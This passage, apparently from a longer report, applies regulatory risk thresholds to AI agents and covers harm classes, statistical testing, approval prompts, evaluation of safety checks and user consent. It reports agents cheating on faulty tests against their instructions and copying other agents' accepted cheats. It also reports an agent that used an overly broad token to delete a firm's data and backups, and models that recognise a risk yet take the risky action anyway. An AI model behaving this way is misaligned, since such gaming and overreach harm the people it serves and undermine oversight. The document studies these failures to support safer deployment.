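HSE sorts risks into three bands. It rules out an activity whose risk is above the ceiling, however large the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. It calls a risk below 1 in a million a year "broadly acceptable". A risk between those two levels is tolerable for the sake of its benefits if whoever creates it has assessed it properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically.

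The scheme combines three older rules, each of which HSE thinks goes wrong on its own. A fixed right to protection can lead officials to plan for unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits sets no limit on the risk one person may have to bear. Requiring the best available technology would hold furniture workshops to the same standard of cleanliness as medicine factories. HSE therefore uses a right to protection to set the maximum risk, relies mainly on costs and benefits below that maximum, and takes good technology into account at every level of risk.

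HSE justifies the lower boundary by comparing it with the background risk of death, which is about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime. An extra risk of 1 in a million is one ten-thousandth of that. The upper boundary comes from HSE's earlier work on nuclear power stations, which it first published in 1988 on Sir Frank Layfield's recommendation.

The ceiling of 1 in 1,000 hardly matters in practice. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was far lower, at 1 in 12,984 in farming and related work and 1 in 21,438 in construction. HSE concedes that its upper limits "rarely bite", because they reflect international agreements and the activities that are hardest to control. Most of the pressure to improve safety comes from the duty to reduce risks that are already below the ceiling.

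That duty rests on a 1949 court case, *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*. An employer can refuse a safety measure only by showing that its cost in money, time or trouble is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a machine guard would halve a 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death for each of 100 workers, and would last ten years. On average it would prevent 100 × 0.00005 × 10 = 0.05 deaths. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001, so the guard's benefit is worth £50,000. If the guard cost £60,000, the employer would probably still have to fit it, because the cost is only slightly more than the benefit. If it cost £5 million, the employer could probably refuse. The judgment sets no ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so cases between these two are open to argument.

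Often nobody needs to do this sum, because HSE can start from existing good practice and ask whether anything more is reasonable. This part of the scheme suits agents best. Once Railway had added its 48-hour delay to deletions, another hosting company would have struggled to argue that such a delay was impracticable. A regulator could make the case for the delay without knowing how often agents delete databases.

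Averages can also hide people at much higher risk. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1,510,000 people in Britain each year, which is below the "broadly acceptable" line. HSE still took enforcement action, because some landlords skipped cheap safety checks and left their tenants, often young people, in more danger than the average suggests. Public concern can also lead governments to regulate activities whose measured risk is low. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began to license providers of adventure activities, even though the consultation paper had noted that the historic risk of death was low.

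### Limits on large accidents

A limit on each person's risk doesn't reflect how many people could die at once. To account for this, regulators use a frequency-number curve, or FN-curve, which shows how often an accident is likely to kill N or more people, for each value of N. This is the curve Kaplan and Garrick wanted to keep, with deaths as the measure of damage. The regulator draws a limit line on the same chart, and the site's curve must stay below it.

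HSE gives one point on its line: an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Drawing the rest of the line requires a position on the question Linnerooth-Buyer raised, of whether many deaths in one event are worse than the same number spread out, and by how much. If the permitted frequency multiplied by the number of deaths stays constant, the limit for 500 or more deaths is 1 in 50,000 a year. If the permitted frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths, the limit is 1 in 500,000 a year.

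HSE derived its point from Canvey Island, a group of industrial installations beside the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to residents, the operators made improvements, and ministers then judged the remaining risk just tolerable. This method also relies on revealed preference, using ministers' choices instead of consumers', and is open to the same objection as Starr's charts. The fact that ministers accepted a risk at one site, where the plants and houses already existed, is weak evidence for a general limit. HSE warns that the criterion may not apply to a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

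HSE uses different criteria for proposed houses. Refusing permission to build beside a chemical plant costs little compared with altering an existing plant and the estate next to it. The same danger can therefore be tolerable for existing residents and a good reason to turn new ones away. Likewise, an agent is easier to restrict before a firm has reorganised its work around it.

### A thousandth of other risks, and one in a million

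The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tied its safety goals to risks that people already faced. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer. If other accidents kill 5 in every 10,000 people a year, the first goal allows a yearly risk of death of 1 in 2 million. The goals were not binding, but they influenced later decisions about which improvements to require at existing plants.

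The 0.1% goal keeps reactors a small part of anyone's overall risk, which is easy to explain to people who live nearby. But the permitted risk depends on how common ordinary accidents are. If they became twice as common, reactors could kill twice as many people and still meet the goal. A similar goal for agents, set at 0.1% of the losses from human clerical error, would allow greater losses in industries where clerks are more careless.

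The one-in-a-million standard began as a way to define zero drug residue in food. American law allowed farmers to give livestock certain cancer-causing drugs, such as the synthetic hormone DES, only if no residue remained in the food. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could never conclude that no trace was left, so it needed a risk small enough to treat as zero. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the residue limit corresponds to a maximum lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 1 million in the test animals. According to *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, an unsigned set of notes that quotes the agency's documents, the FDA proposed 1 in 100 million in 1973, called that level arbitrary, and moved to 1 in a million in 1977.

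Other agencies then borrowed the number for uses such as hazardous waste cleanup. Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, traced it to the FDA after none of the agencies contacted could explain its origin. An arbitrary number can still be sensible, but agencies that didn't know where this one came from could hardly have checked whether a figure chosen for traces of a drug in beef suited a contaminated industrial site.

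Regulators also use "one in a million" to mean different things. HSE's figure is a yearly risk of death, while the FDA's is a lifetime risk of cancer. The table shows both on a common scale, along with the NRC's accident goal at the accident rate assumed above.

| Limit | Per year | Over 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| HSE ceiling for the public (death) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 143 |
| HSE "broadly acceptable" line (death) | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 14,000 |
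| NRC accident goal (prompt death) | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 29,000 |
| FDA residue limit (cancer) | 1 in 70 million | 1 in 1 million |

The highest and lowest numbers are about 7,000-fold apart, largely because the regulators use them for different purposes. HSE will normally stop an activity whose risk is above its ceiling, while the FDA treats a residue at its limit as absent. Anyone applying one of these numbers to AI agents would need to know which purpose it was set for.

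### No worse than a competent driver

Lawmakers have compared automated vehicles with human drivers instead of choosing an acceptable death rate. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes crashes by people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Anthropic used a lower standard when it compared auto mode with the average user.

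Evidence about the most serious harms accumulates slowly. Suppose competent drivers kill one person per 100 million miles. An equally dangerous fleet would have about a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without a death, so a fleet would have to drive roughly that far without one to show with 95% confidence that it was safer. Injuries are more common, so a difference in injury rates can be detected sooner. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do. That is good evidence about injuries on the roads where its cars operate, but weaker evidence about deaths or other companies' cars.

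Comparing totals can also miss a change in who gets hurt. If an automated fleet halved the deaths of car passengers but doubled those of cyclists, it might kill fewer people overall and still give cyclists a fair complaint. Similarly, a firm's customers could fairly complain about an assistant that made fewer mistakes than a bookkeeper if its mistakes mostly cost them money, while the bookkeeper's mostly cost the firm.

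### People accept options, not risks

HSE's different treatment of old and new houses makes sense if people accept a course of action rather than a level of danger. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) base their analysis on this idea in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a guide written for the NRC. Every decision about acceptable risk is a choice between alternatives and depends on which ones are available, so they conclude that no single number can express the risk a society accepts.

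In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) describes a driver who may take the extra risk of passing a slow car to arrive sooner, but may also put off a trip home until well after the bars have closed because waiting is little trouble. An observer who looked for the driver's "acceptable level" of risk in these two decisions would find two levels. Fischhoff suggests that it might be best to avoid the phrase, since people so easily forget that it refers to a particular choice.

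The 1980 guide sorts methods of deciding into three groups. In professional judgement, technical experts devise a solution, as when HSE relies on good practice. Bootstrapping, as Fischhoff and colleagues call it, uses past decisions as a guide to new ones. Starr's charts, the Canvey Island criterion and the NRC's 0.1% all do this. Formal analysis models the problem and calculates the best option, usually by adding up costs and benefits.

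They judged each method by whether it was comprehensive, logically sound, practical, open to evaluation, politically acceptable, compatible with existing institutions, and helpful for learning from experience. No method met all seven requirements. Each also tends to favour particular interests, so choosing a method is a political decision about "who should rule and what should matter". They recommended using several methods at once so that each might catch mistakes the others miss.

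For the small firm's assistant, an engineer might insist on a delay before deletions, a bootstrapper might compare the assistant's errors with a bookkeeper's, and an analyst might put a price on both. If all three favoured the delay, the choice of method would hardly matter. If they disagreed, the firm would still have to decide, and the guide offers no formula for that. It insists that the public should take part in public decisions, and it advises looking first at how the problem was defined. At PocketOS, for example, much depended on whether the options included delayed deletions.

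### In defence of adding things up

Shrader-Frechette (2005), in *A Defense of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis*, thinks critics have been too hard on this kind of formal analysis, in which the analyst lists every risk, cost and benefit of a policy, converts them into money, and adds them up. Some critics object that good decisions rest on intuition that no formula can capture, and that people often can't tell costs from benefits or put numbers on what they value.

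Shrader-Frechette replies that a method's faults are no reason to drop it until someone offers a better one. She adds that critics who prefer intuition don't explain whose intuition should win when people disagree. And if people couldn't tell costs from benefits, every other way of making policy would fail as well. These replies work well against anyone who would replace analysis with wisdom, but less well against HSE's scheme or the 1980 guide, which keep the analysis and add other tests.

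Other critics say that adding up gains and losses ignores rights and fairness. Shrader-Frechette answers that analysts can give extra weight to risks that fall unfairly, or to losses among the worst-off. The assistant that saves a firm $10,000 a year and costs its customers $2,000 produces a net gain of $8,000 if every dollar counts equally. If each dollar lost by a customer counts five times, the net gain is zero, and at six times the assistant does more harm than good. The method can express nearly any view of fairness, but someone has to choose the weights, and in this example the result depends on that choice.

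Shrader-Frechette reports a suggestion by the decision analyst Ralph Keeney that rights could be weighed too, by giving any outcome that violates a right a value of minus infinity. This works if an action is certain to violate the right, but not if the outcome is uncertain, because any probability above zero multiplied by minus infinity is still minus infinity. An option with a one-in-a-billion chance of violating the right would therefore rank as low as one certain to violate it. A ceiling on the probability, like HSE's, protects the right without this problem.

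Shrader-Frechette mostly blames users of the method, including Starr, for presenting their own values as objective results. One proposed remedy is for groups with different ethical assumptions to produce rival analyses of the same project. This is close to the position of Fischhoff and colleagues, who also think a value-free method is impossible. Sunstein leans further towards experts. Shrader-Frechette's 2003 review, *Risk and Reason*, quotes him calling his book partly "a plea for a large role for technocrats".

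In his 1994 article, Fischhoff proposes a stricter test, under which a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. The firm with the assistant would have to compensate its customers for their $2,000 loss, perhaps through lower prices, and would keep $8,000. Fischhoff doesn't expect officials to interview everyone, and would settle for trade-offs that most people would accept if they understood them. His test gives the customers protection that a single total doesn't, but finding out what each group gains and loses is much harder than estimating that total.

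### Thresholds for frontier AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, apply these ideas to the most capable general-purpose models. They have disasters in mind, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or terrorists acquiring a biological weapon. They distinguish a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of a harm, from a capability threshold, which is something a model can do that triggers extra safeguards. (A third kind, based on the computation used in training, is easy to measure but such a poor guide to danger that they would use it only to pick out models for closer inspection.)

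A company that won't release a model that adds more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a $10 billion cyberattack has set a risk threshold. If it requires extra safeguards for any model that can break into a well-defended network unaided, it has set a capability threshold. Testers can check the capability threshold on a simulated network, but to check the risk threshold they would also have to estimate how many criminals would use the model and how well their targets would defend themselves.

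According to Koessler and colleagues, a limit stated as a risk concerns the harm itself and lets a company treat different dangers consistently. They also say that setting the limit in advance makes it harder for the company to decide after testing that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to produce a low estimate.

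They therefore recommend a compromise in which companies set risk thresholds, work out which capabilities would push the risk above them, and use those capabilities as the main trigger for safeguards. In their view, risk estimates should inform decisions but not settle them, at least until the estimates improve. They also think regulators should eventually set the limits, because regulators have the most legitimate claim to decide what risk society should bear.

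The compromise doesn't remove the uncertainty. If nobody can estimate the chance of a cyberattack well enough to decide on a release, the same estimate is also unreliable for choosing the capability that triggers safeguards. The main benefit of the compromise is that it makes the reasoning visible. Outsiders can dispute an assumption about the number of attackers if the company has written it down, but they can dispute little if the company states only a capability threshold.

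When Koessler and colleagues wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published capability thresholds, and 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risks, which they were free to define by capability. OpenAI did so again when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework described severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it defined its "High" and "Critical" levels by what a model could do and set no maximum probability for such harm. OpenAI thus used capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommended, but without the risk threshold that was supposed to guide them.

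### What is different about agents

Most of these limits are on deaths, and agents mostly cause other kinds of harm. HSE values injuries by comparing how people rate them against the risk of death, but it would be odd to measure a lost car booking as a tiny fraction of a death. Money is a more natural unit, and Koessler and colleagues allow thresholds based on economic damage. Such thresholds need care because the same loss can matter far more to a small firm than to a large one.

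An agent's everyday mistakes, such as wrong invoices, are common enough for a provider to estimate their frequency from records, which nobody can do for biological attacks. The main objection to risk thresholds is therefore much weaker for these mistakes, but it remains strong for rare ones, such as the loss of a whole client archive.

The exposed population is harder to define for AI agents than for reactors. The NRC's goals concern people who live near a reactor, and a planner can map that area. No map could have identified in advance the stranger whose gym reservation an agent cancelled. HSE expects employers to deal only with risks they control. A railway, for example, needn't consider whether higher fares will push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous. Under the same rule, no firm would be responsible for the total risk to a customer who deals with 30 firms.

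Agents also change much faster than most of what these regulators oversee. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. Engineers can gather evidence for such a figure because an aircraft design stays much the same for years. A provider may replace an agent's model every few months, and a deployer can change its permissions in a minute. A million safe actions by last spring's version are only indirect evidence about this autumn's, and very weak evidence about an agent that has since gained access to the company's bank account. HSE's periodic reviews would come too late for such changes. The provider would have to review the risk whenever it changed the model, and the deployer whenever it changed the permissions, and each would need to tell the other.

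## How could a harm threshold for an agent be written and tested?

A harm threshold is a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be before someone must stop the assistant, restrict it or make it ask before acting. To write one, the small firm's owner and the assistant's provider would have to sort the possible harms into classes, choose a yearly limit for each class, and convert each yearly limit into a testable limit per action.

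### Sorting the harms

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide to building agents, lists five things to consider before interrupting an agent: whether the action is reversible, whether it affects other people or outside systems, what it costs, how confident the agent is about what the user wants, and whether it has done the same thing before. The first three determine how bad a mistake would be, so they can define the classes, while the last two should be used to estimate how likely a mistake is.

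When Anthropic graded flagged coding sessions for harm, it gave 0 to a fully reversible action, such as overwriting a scratch file, and 10 to irreversible harm across a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. Combining severity, reach and reversibility in one number makes sessions easy to rank. But the published description doesn't cover harm to people outside the company. This matters because a firm's owner can accept a loss of the firm's money much more easily than a loss of a customer's money.

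It also helps to define the classes by facts that people can check, such as whether a backup exists or whether an email leaves the firm, because people are less likely to disagree about these than about whether an action is "risky". For *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, who each judged 125 actions by coding agents. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe and the cautious one only 45. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Turan chose many borderline actions, and human reviewers might agree more or less than simulated ones.

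The table gives one possible threshold for the assistant, which takes 50,000 actions a year, 400 of them irreversible. The yearly limits and the number of payments are invented.

| Class | Example | Who bears the loss | Yearly limit | Actions that could cause it | Limit per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Misfiled document | Firm | 50 errors | 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Recoverable loss | Supplier paid twice | Firm | 1 error every two years | 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
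| Irreversible error | Private details emailed to the wrong person | Customer | 1% chance of any | 400 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Ruin | Client archive lost for good | Firm and all its clients | 1-in-10,000 chance | 400 | 1 in 4 million |

For chances this small, the limit per action is roughly the yearly limit divided by the number of actions a year. Even if a million firms all stayed at the limit on ruin, about 100 of them would be ruined each year.

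The number of actions that could cause ruin depends on the assistant's permissions. If it could find an access token as broad as the one at PocketOS, any of its 50,000 actions might destroy the archive, and the limit per action would fall to 1 in 500 million. If only ten actions a year could affect the archive, a limit of 1 in 100,000 would be enough, which is far easier to meet.

Limits of this size aren't unusual in computing. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure computer networks, sets a target of about 1 damaged run in 100,000. A run counts as damaged if even one service that worked beforehand fails. According to the benchmark's paper, no system was near the target as of September 2026.

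### How many clean trials?

To check the limit of 1 in 40,000, the provider could run the assistant many times and count its irreversible errors. Suppose it finds none in n trials. If the true chance of error is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably consistent with the record is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

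When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. To bring the bound down to 1 in 40,000, the provider needs 120,000 trials without a failure.

Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of their methods, says the medical literature first discussed the rule in 1975. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula that also works at other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6, and the provider would need about 184,000 clean trials.

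An assistant that meets the limit can still fail this test. One that errs once in 80,000 actions, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 120,000 trials without an error, and one that errs once in 400,000 has a 74% chance. If one error occurs, the provider needs about 190,000 trials in total, with no further errors, to support the same claim.

A clean record is also weak evidence of safety if nobody would have noticed an error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of drug trials to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before trusting a report of no harm. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote for the Australian government, points out that programs can check software and its errors surface quickly, whereas a qualified person must assess legal work. The assistant's emails are closer to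 legal work. If checkers notice only half of the assistant's errors, the upper bound doubles to 6/n and the provider needs 240,000 clean trials.

Not every run counts as a separate trial. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results published by AI developers. One of OpenAI's results came from repeated runs of a single task, while one of Anthropic's counted tasks, each with up to 30 attempts. Neither count can be used directly as n in the formula. Suppose the provider runs 1,200 tasks 100 times each, and the assistant either always or never fails at a given task. If all 120,000 runs are clean, the provider still has only 1,200 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 400.

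The small firm would take 300 years to perform 120,000 irreversible actions. A million such firms together would perform them in under three hours, but any errors would harm real customers. The provider would therefore have to run most of the trials in simulation, where errors harm no real customers but the assistant may behave differently.

### Knowing that an action is risky

An agent has to be tested in trials, even though asking the model which actions are dangerous would take much less work, because a model can recognise that an action is risky and still take it. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models in three ways on 328 cases in which an agent had done something risky. When given a general description of the case and asked whether the action was risky, models said yes more than 98% of the time. When shown the full record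 of the agent's work, they recognised the risk in 60% to 88% of cases. When put in the agent's position just before the mistake, they acted safely less than 26% of the time.

These cases were chosen because earlier agents had gone wrong in them, so the models would do better on ordinary work. Another model simulated the tools, and the models under test, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. But Tang and colleagues found no sign that the gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it was smaller in the more capable models. They narrowed the gap by having a second copy of the same model check each proposed action, which raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of safe behaviour from 18% to 80%.

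Evidence from newer models is mixed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. Among agents running one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw such a cheat. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than a GPT model did. Some recent agents can evidently follow a rule that others break, but a provider can't tell which kind it has by asking whether the agent knows the rule.

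### Harms too rare to test

Testing the limit on ruin directly would take 12 million clean trials, which is too many for any realistic simulation of a firm. The provider can make testing easier by ensuring that ruin requires two separate failures. Suppose the chance that the assistant deletes the archive is at most 1 in 2,000, and the chance that the backup then fails is also at most 1 in 2,000. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is at most 1 in 4 million, and 6,000 clean trials each of the assistant and the backup are more than enough to support that claim.

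The saving disappears if the failures share a cause, as they did at PocketOS, where one command deleted both the data and the backups. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that if a hidden condition causes both steps to happen together, the chance of both equals the chance of one. The firm's chance of ruin would then be 1 in 2,000, even though each part had passed its test.

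They also show that how much safety a clean test record demonstrates depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Suppose a harmful task has four steps, and the agent fails all ten tests of each step. If every failure sends it back to the start of the task, those 40 tests show, with 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress, they support the same claim for only 10 attempts. The PocketOS agent kept going when its login details didn't work and found a token elsewhere, so tests that restart after each failure would understate the danger from an agent like it.

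All this assumes that someone has thought of the harm. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule for when to stop testing for failures nobody has listed. The method keeps updating an upper bound on the chance that the next test session will contain a new kind of failure. The developer can check the bound after every session and stop once it is low enough, without invalidating the bound's 95% guarantee. On a collection of about 5,000 real coding sessions, the bound fell below 10% after 3,045 sessions on average.

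This estimates how often failures in Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category occur, but not how much harm they do. The next new failure might be a spelling mistake or the loss of the archive. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on expected harm if an event too rare to detect can do unlimited harm. The firm can, however, limit the harm a failure can do. A daily cap on payments, for example, limits the loss from payment errors, whether or not they were on the list.

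### When should the assistant ask?

Until the assistant has passed its tests, the firm might have it ask before acting. Let p be the chance of an error and L the loss it would cause. If the assistant simply acts, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the reviewer catches a share d of the errors and the interruption costs c, so the expected total is c + (1 − d) × p × L. Asking is cheaper when

c + (1 − d) × p × L < p × L, which simplifies to p × L × d > c.

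Suppose the chance of error is 1 in 1,000 and an error costs $2,000. An interruption takes 20 seconds of the owner's time, which costs $0.22 at $40 an hour. The table compares a perfect reviewer with the testers in Anthropic's study, overall and after 50 or more prompts.

| Reviewer | Share of errors caught (d) | Loss avoided per request | Gain after the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | $2.00 | $1.78 |
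| Testers overall | 13.6% | $0.27 | $0.05 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $0.10 | −$0.12 |

Review pays for itself if the reviewer catches at least about 11% of errors. Across 400 irreversible actions, a perfect reviewer would save the firm about $711 a year, while a tired one would cost it about $49. The tired reviewer becomes worthwhile only when an error costs more than about $4,400.

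*The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends approval for every irreversible action, which is sensible if the chance of error is unknown. But if the assistant errs only once in 40,000 actions, a perfect review of an action that could do $2,000 of damage saves an average of 5 cents. A cautious firm could use the upper bound from the rule of three as its p. With a perfect reviewer, it would stop asking about these $2,000 actions after roughly 27,000 trials without an error, but would still ask about actions that could do much more damage.

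The catch rate also depends on how often the assistant asks. Turan modelled a reviewer who catches everything in the first 25 reviews and then gets steadily worse. When this reviewer was sent 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when the reviewer was sent every action. That result follows largely from the assumption about fatigue, which Turan didn't measure. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) has field evidence on people who review code written by agents. Among those whose approval rate changed noticeably over time, 65% came to approve more and 35% less.

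The figure of $0.22 may be too low, because it leaves out the time the assistant spends waiting. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, separate the costs of notifying a person, of the person's answer and of the delay. They study agents that lack a piece of information, such as which discounts a shop can combine, and assume that the person always answers correctly. An agent with other work to do can ask early and carry on while it waits. When several agents share one person, each question also delays the others, so no agent can work out the best time to ask from its own task alone. If waiting cost the firm another 10 cents per request, review at the testers' overall catch rate would cost more than it saved.

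An automated check could choose which actions reach the owner, but it would also flag some harmless ones. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a check that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions produces 10,000 false alarms in a million. For the small firm, that means about 500 a year, or two each working day. The same work recommends using the simplest method that can settle a question. A fixed rule is enough to block a payment to an unknown account, and it avoids the mistakes a human reviewer might make when tired.

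The result changes when the loss falls on someone else. Suppose $200 of the $2,000 falls on the firm and $1,800 on a customer. If the firm counts only its own loss, even a perfect review saves it $0.20, which is less than the $0.22 it costs. The firm would never ask, although each request would save the firm and the customer $2.00 together. L therefore has to include everyone's losses.

Counting everyone's losses still isn't enough to protect the customer. When review catches only 5% of errors, asking wastes money, but acting without asking still carries an expected loss of $2.00 each time, or $800 a year, most of it borne by customers. An action isn't acceptable just because a prompt would be useless. If the assistant exceeds the limit for irreversible errors and prompts don't help, the firm has to restrict the assistant's permissions or improve the review.

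### Judging a change to the assistant

A provider that has tested the assistant will soon want to change it, perhaps by adding a check that refuses suspicious actions and lets the assistant try another way, as Anthropic's auto mode usually does. The provider's old logs can't show what the assistant would do after a refusal, because they were recorded before any of its actions could be refused.

In October 2026, *AGENT-RISK*, by Zhao, Xu and colleagues, proposed a way to use the logs where they still apply. The provider replays each recorded job and finds the first step where the new check would have acted differently. If there is no such step, the provider keeps the old result. If the check would have ended the job, the provider counts any harm up to that point and applies a value it set in advance for jobs cut short. If the assistant would have carried on, the provider restores a saved copy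 of the system from just before the refusal and reruns the rest of the job.

They tried this on 7,200 jobs in a sealed test environment, where "harm" meant breaking a set policy. A lenient check would have intervened in 14% of jobs and a strict one in 41%. They had decided beforehand to approve a check only if they could show that it kept harm to at most 25% of jobs and still let the agent complete enough tasks.

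| Check | Harm rate, from the log alone | After rerunning the blocked jobs | In live runs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 24% to 34% | 27.9% | 28.8% | Reject |
| Strict | 10% to 45% | 15.8% | 16.5% | Approve |

The log alone wasn't enough to decide either case. The reruns led to the same decisions as the live runs and used half the agent calls that a large enough live test would have needed. A provider that treated every refusal as the end of the job would have estimated the lenient check's harm rate at just under 25% and might have approved the check.

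The method works best for small changes. When Zhao and colleagues swapped in a new model, it reproduced none of the 99 logged jobs they compared, so they couldn't use the old log to predict how any of those jobs would turn out. The method also assumes that the agent doesn't know about the new check. When they announced the check in the agent's instructions, the agent gave up on more jobs than they had predicted from the log. Harm rates of 16% to 29% are also thousands of times higher than 1 in 40,000. For harms that rare, the provider would still need an enormous number of trials, even if it could concentrate them on the jobs that the change affects.

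### Failures that spread

The limits per action assume that one error doesn't make another more likely. Within a single job, that may be roughly right. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that coding agents failed at a roughly constant rate per request over chains of 20 requests. But when agents share work, one agent's error can make another's more likely. Zhao and colleagues had a second agent continue from the files a first had left, and cases where both agents broke the policy were four times as common as their separate rates predicted. If the deletion and the backup failure in the earlier example were linked as strongly, the chance of ruin would be 1 in a million instead of 1 in 4 million.

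Vaid studied larger groups. In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent worked on a programming problem for five rounds and could see the latest code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

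The comparison between neighbours doesn't by itself prove that agents copied each other, because agents in the same part of a network may have had other things in common. For example, agents were also somewhat more likely to cheat after seeing honest teammates fail the faulty test. But in separate experiments Vaid changed only what an agent saw in the shared record, and cheating rose sharply when the record contained an accepted cheat. The results may not apply to agents handling a firm's emails and payments, because every task was a programming problem with a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. On the second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

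If something similar happened with business assistants, testing them one at a time could miss most of the risk. Suppose assistants share a record of past work, and each normally makes an irreversible error once in 40,000 actions, but once in 100 after seeing a bad example. If 1% of actions follow a bad example, the average rate is about 1 in 8,000, five times the limit. Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see other agents' graded work. A provider could plant one wrong payment in the shared record and count how many assistants repeat it.

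Refusing the wrong payment may not stop other assistants from copying it. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all attempts to cheat but left them in the record, 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better, keeping cheating in the networks to 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. The firm's owner would do well to remove a rejected payment from the records the other assistants read, or at least attach a note explaining what was wrong with it.

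## When does a user's agreement count as consent, and how far should the agent defer to it?

The owner of the small firm has probably agreed to the assistant several times, by accepting its terms of service, leaving its settings unchanged, letting it pay suppliers and clicking "approve". If the assistant then loses the firm $2,000, its provider could cite any of these as consent. The philosopher MacLean (2006) explains in *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values* why it matters so much whether the provider is right. Consent distinguishes employment from servitude, and life-saving surgery from an attack with a deadly weapon. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient against their will wrongs them, even if the operation succeeds.

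### What makes agreement valid

Medicine has worked out the conditions in the most detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how, during the 20th century, an ethic of putting patients in charge of their own care replaced the assumption that "doctor knows best". The patient, who is usually no expert, now has a veto over some treatments. For a patient's agreement to an operation to count, it has to meet roughly five conditions, and each applies to agents too:

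- The patient has the relevant information about the operation, its risks and the alternatives. The firm's owner needs to know what the assistant can do, roughly how often it goes wrong and how much a mistake could cost.
- The patient understands it. Crane, for example, misunderstood what his token could do.
- The patient is free to refuse without losing other care. An owner who must accept every permission or lose access to the firm's email has much less freedom.
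- The agreement has a scope. Consent to the removal of an appendix doesn't cover a kidney.
- The patient can withdraw, at least until the surgeon starts cutting.

These conditions should be stricter where more can go wrong. An owner doesn't need to be told the risks before an assistant renames a folder, but should know the most the assistant could lose before letting it transfer money.

Consent in medicine is an imperfect model for consent to an AI agent, because the agent may affect people other than its user. *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) calls scale one of the most prominent differences between the two fields, because medical practice typically involves one patient at a time. An assistant that sorts its owner's files is like a doctor with one patient. When it starts emailing customers, the owner's consent is no longer enough, because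 the customers are affected too.

### Four ways of agreeing

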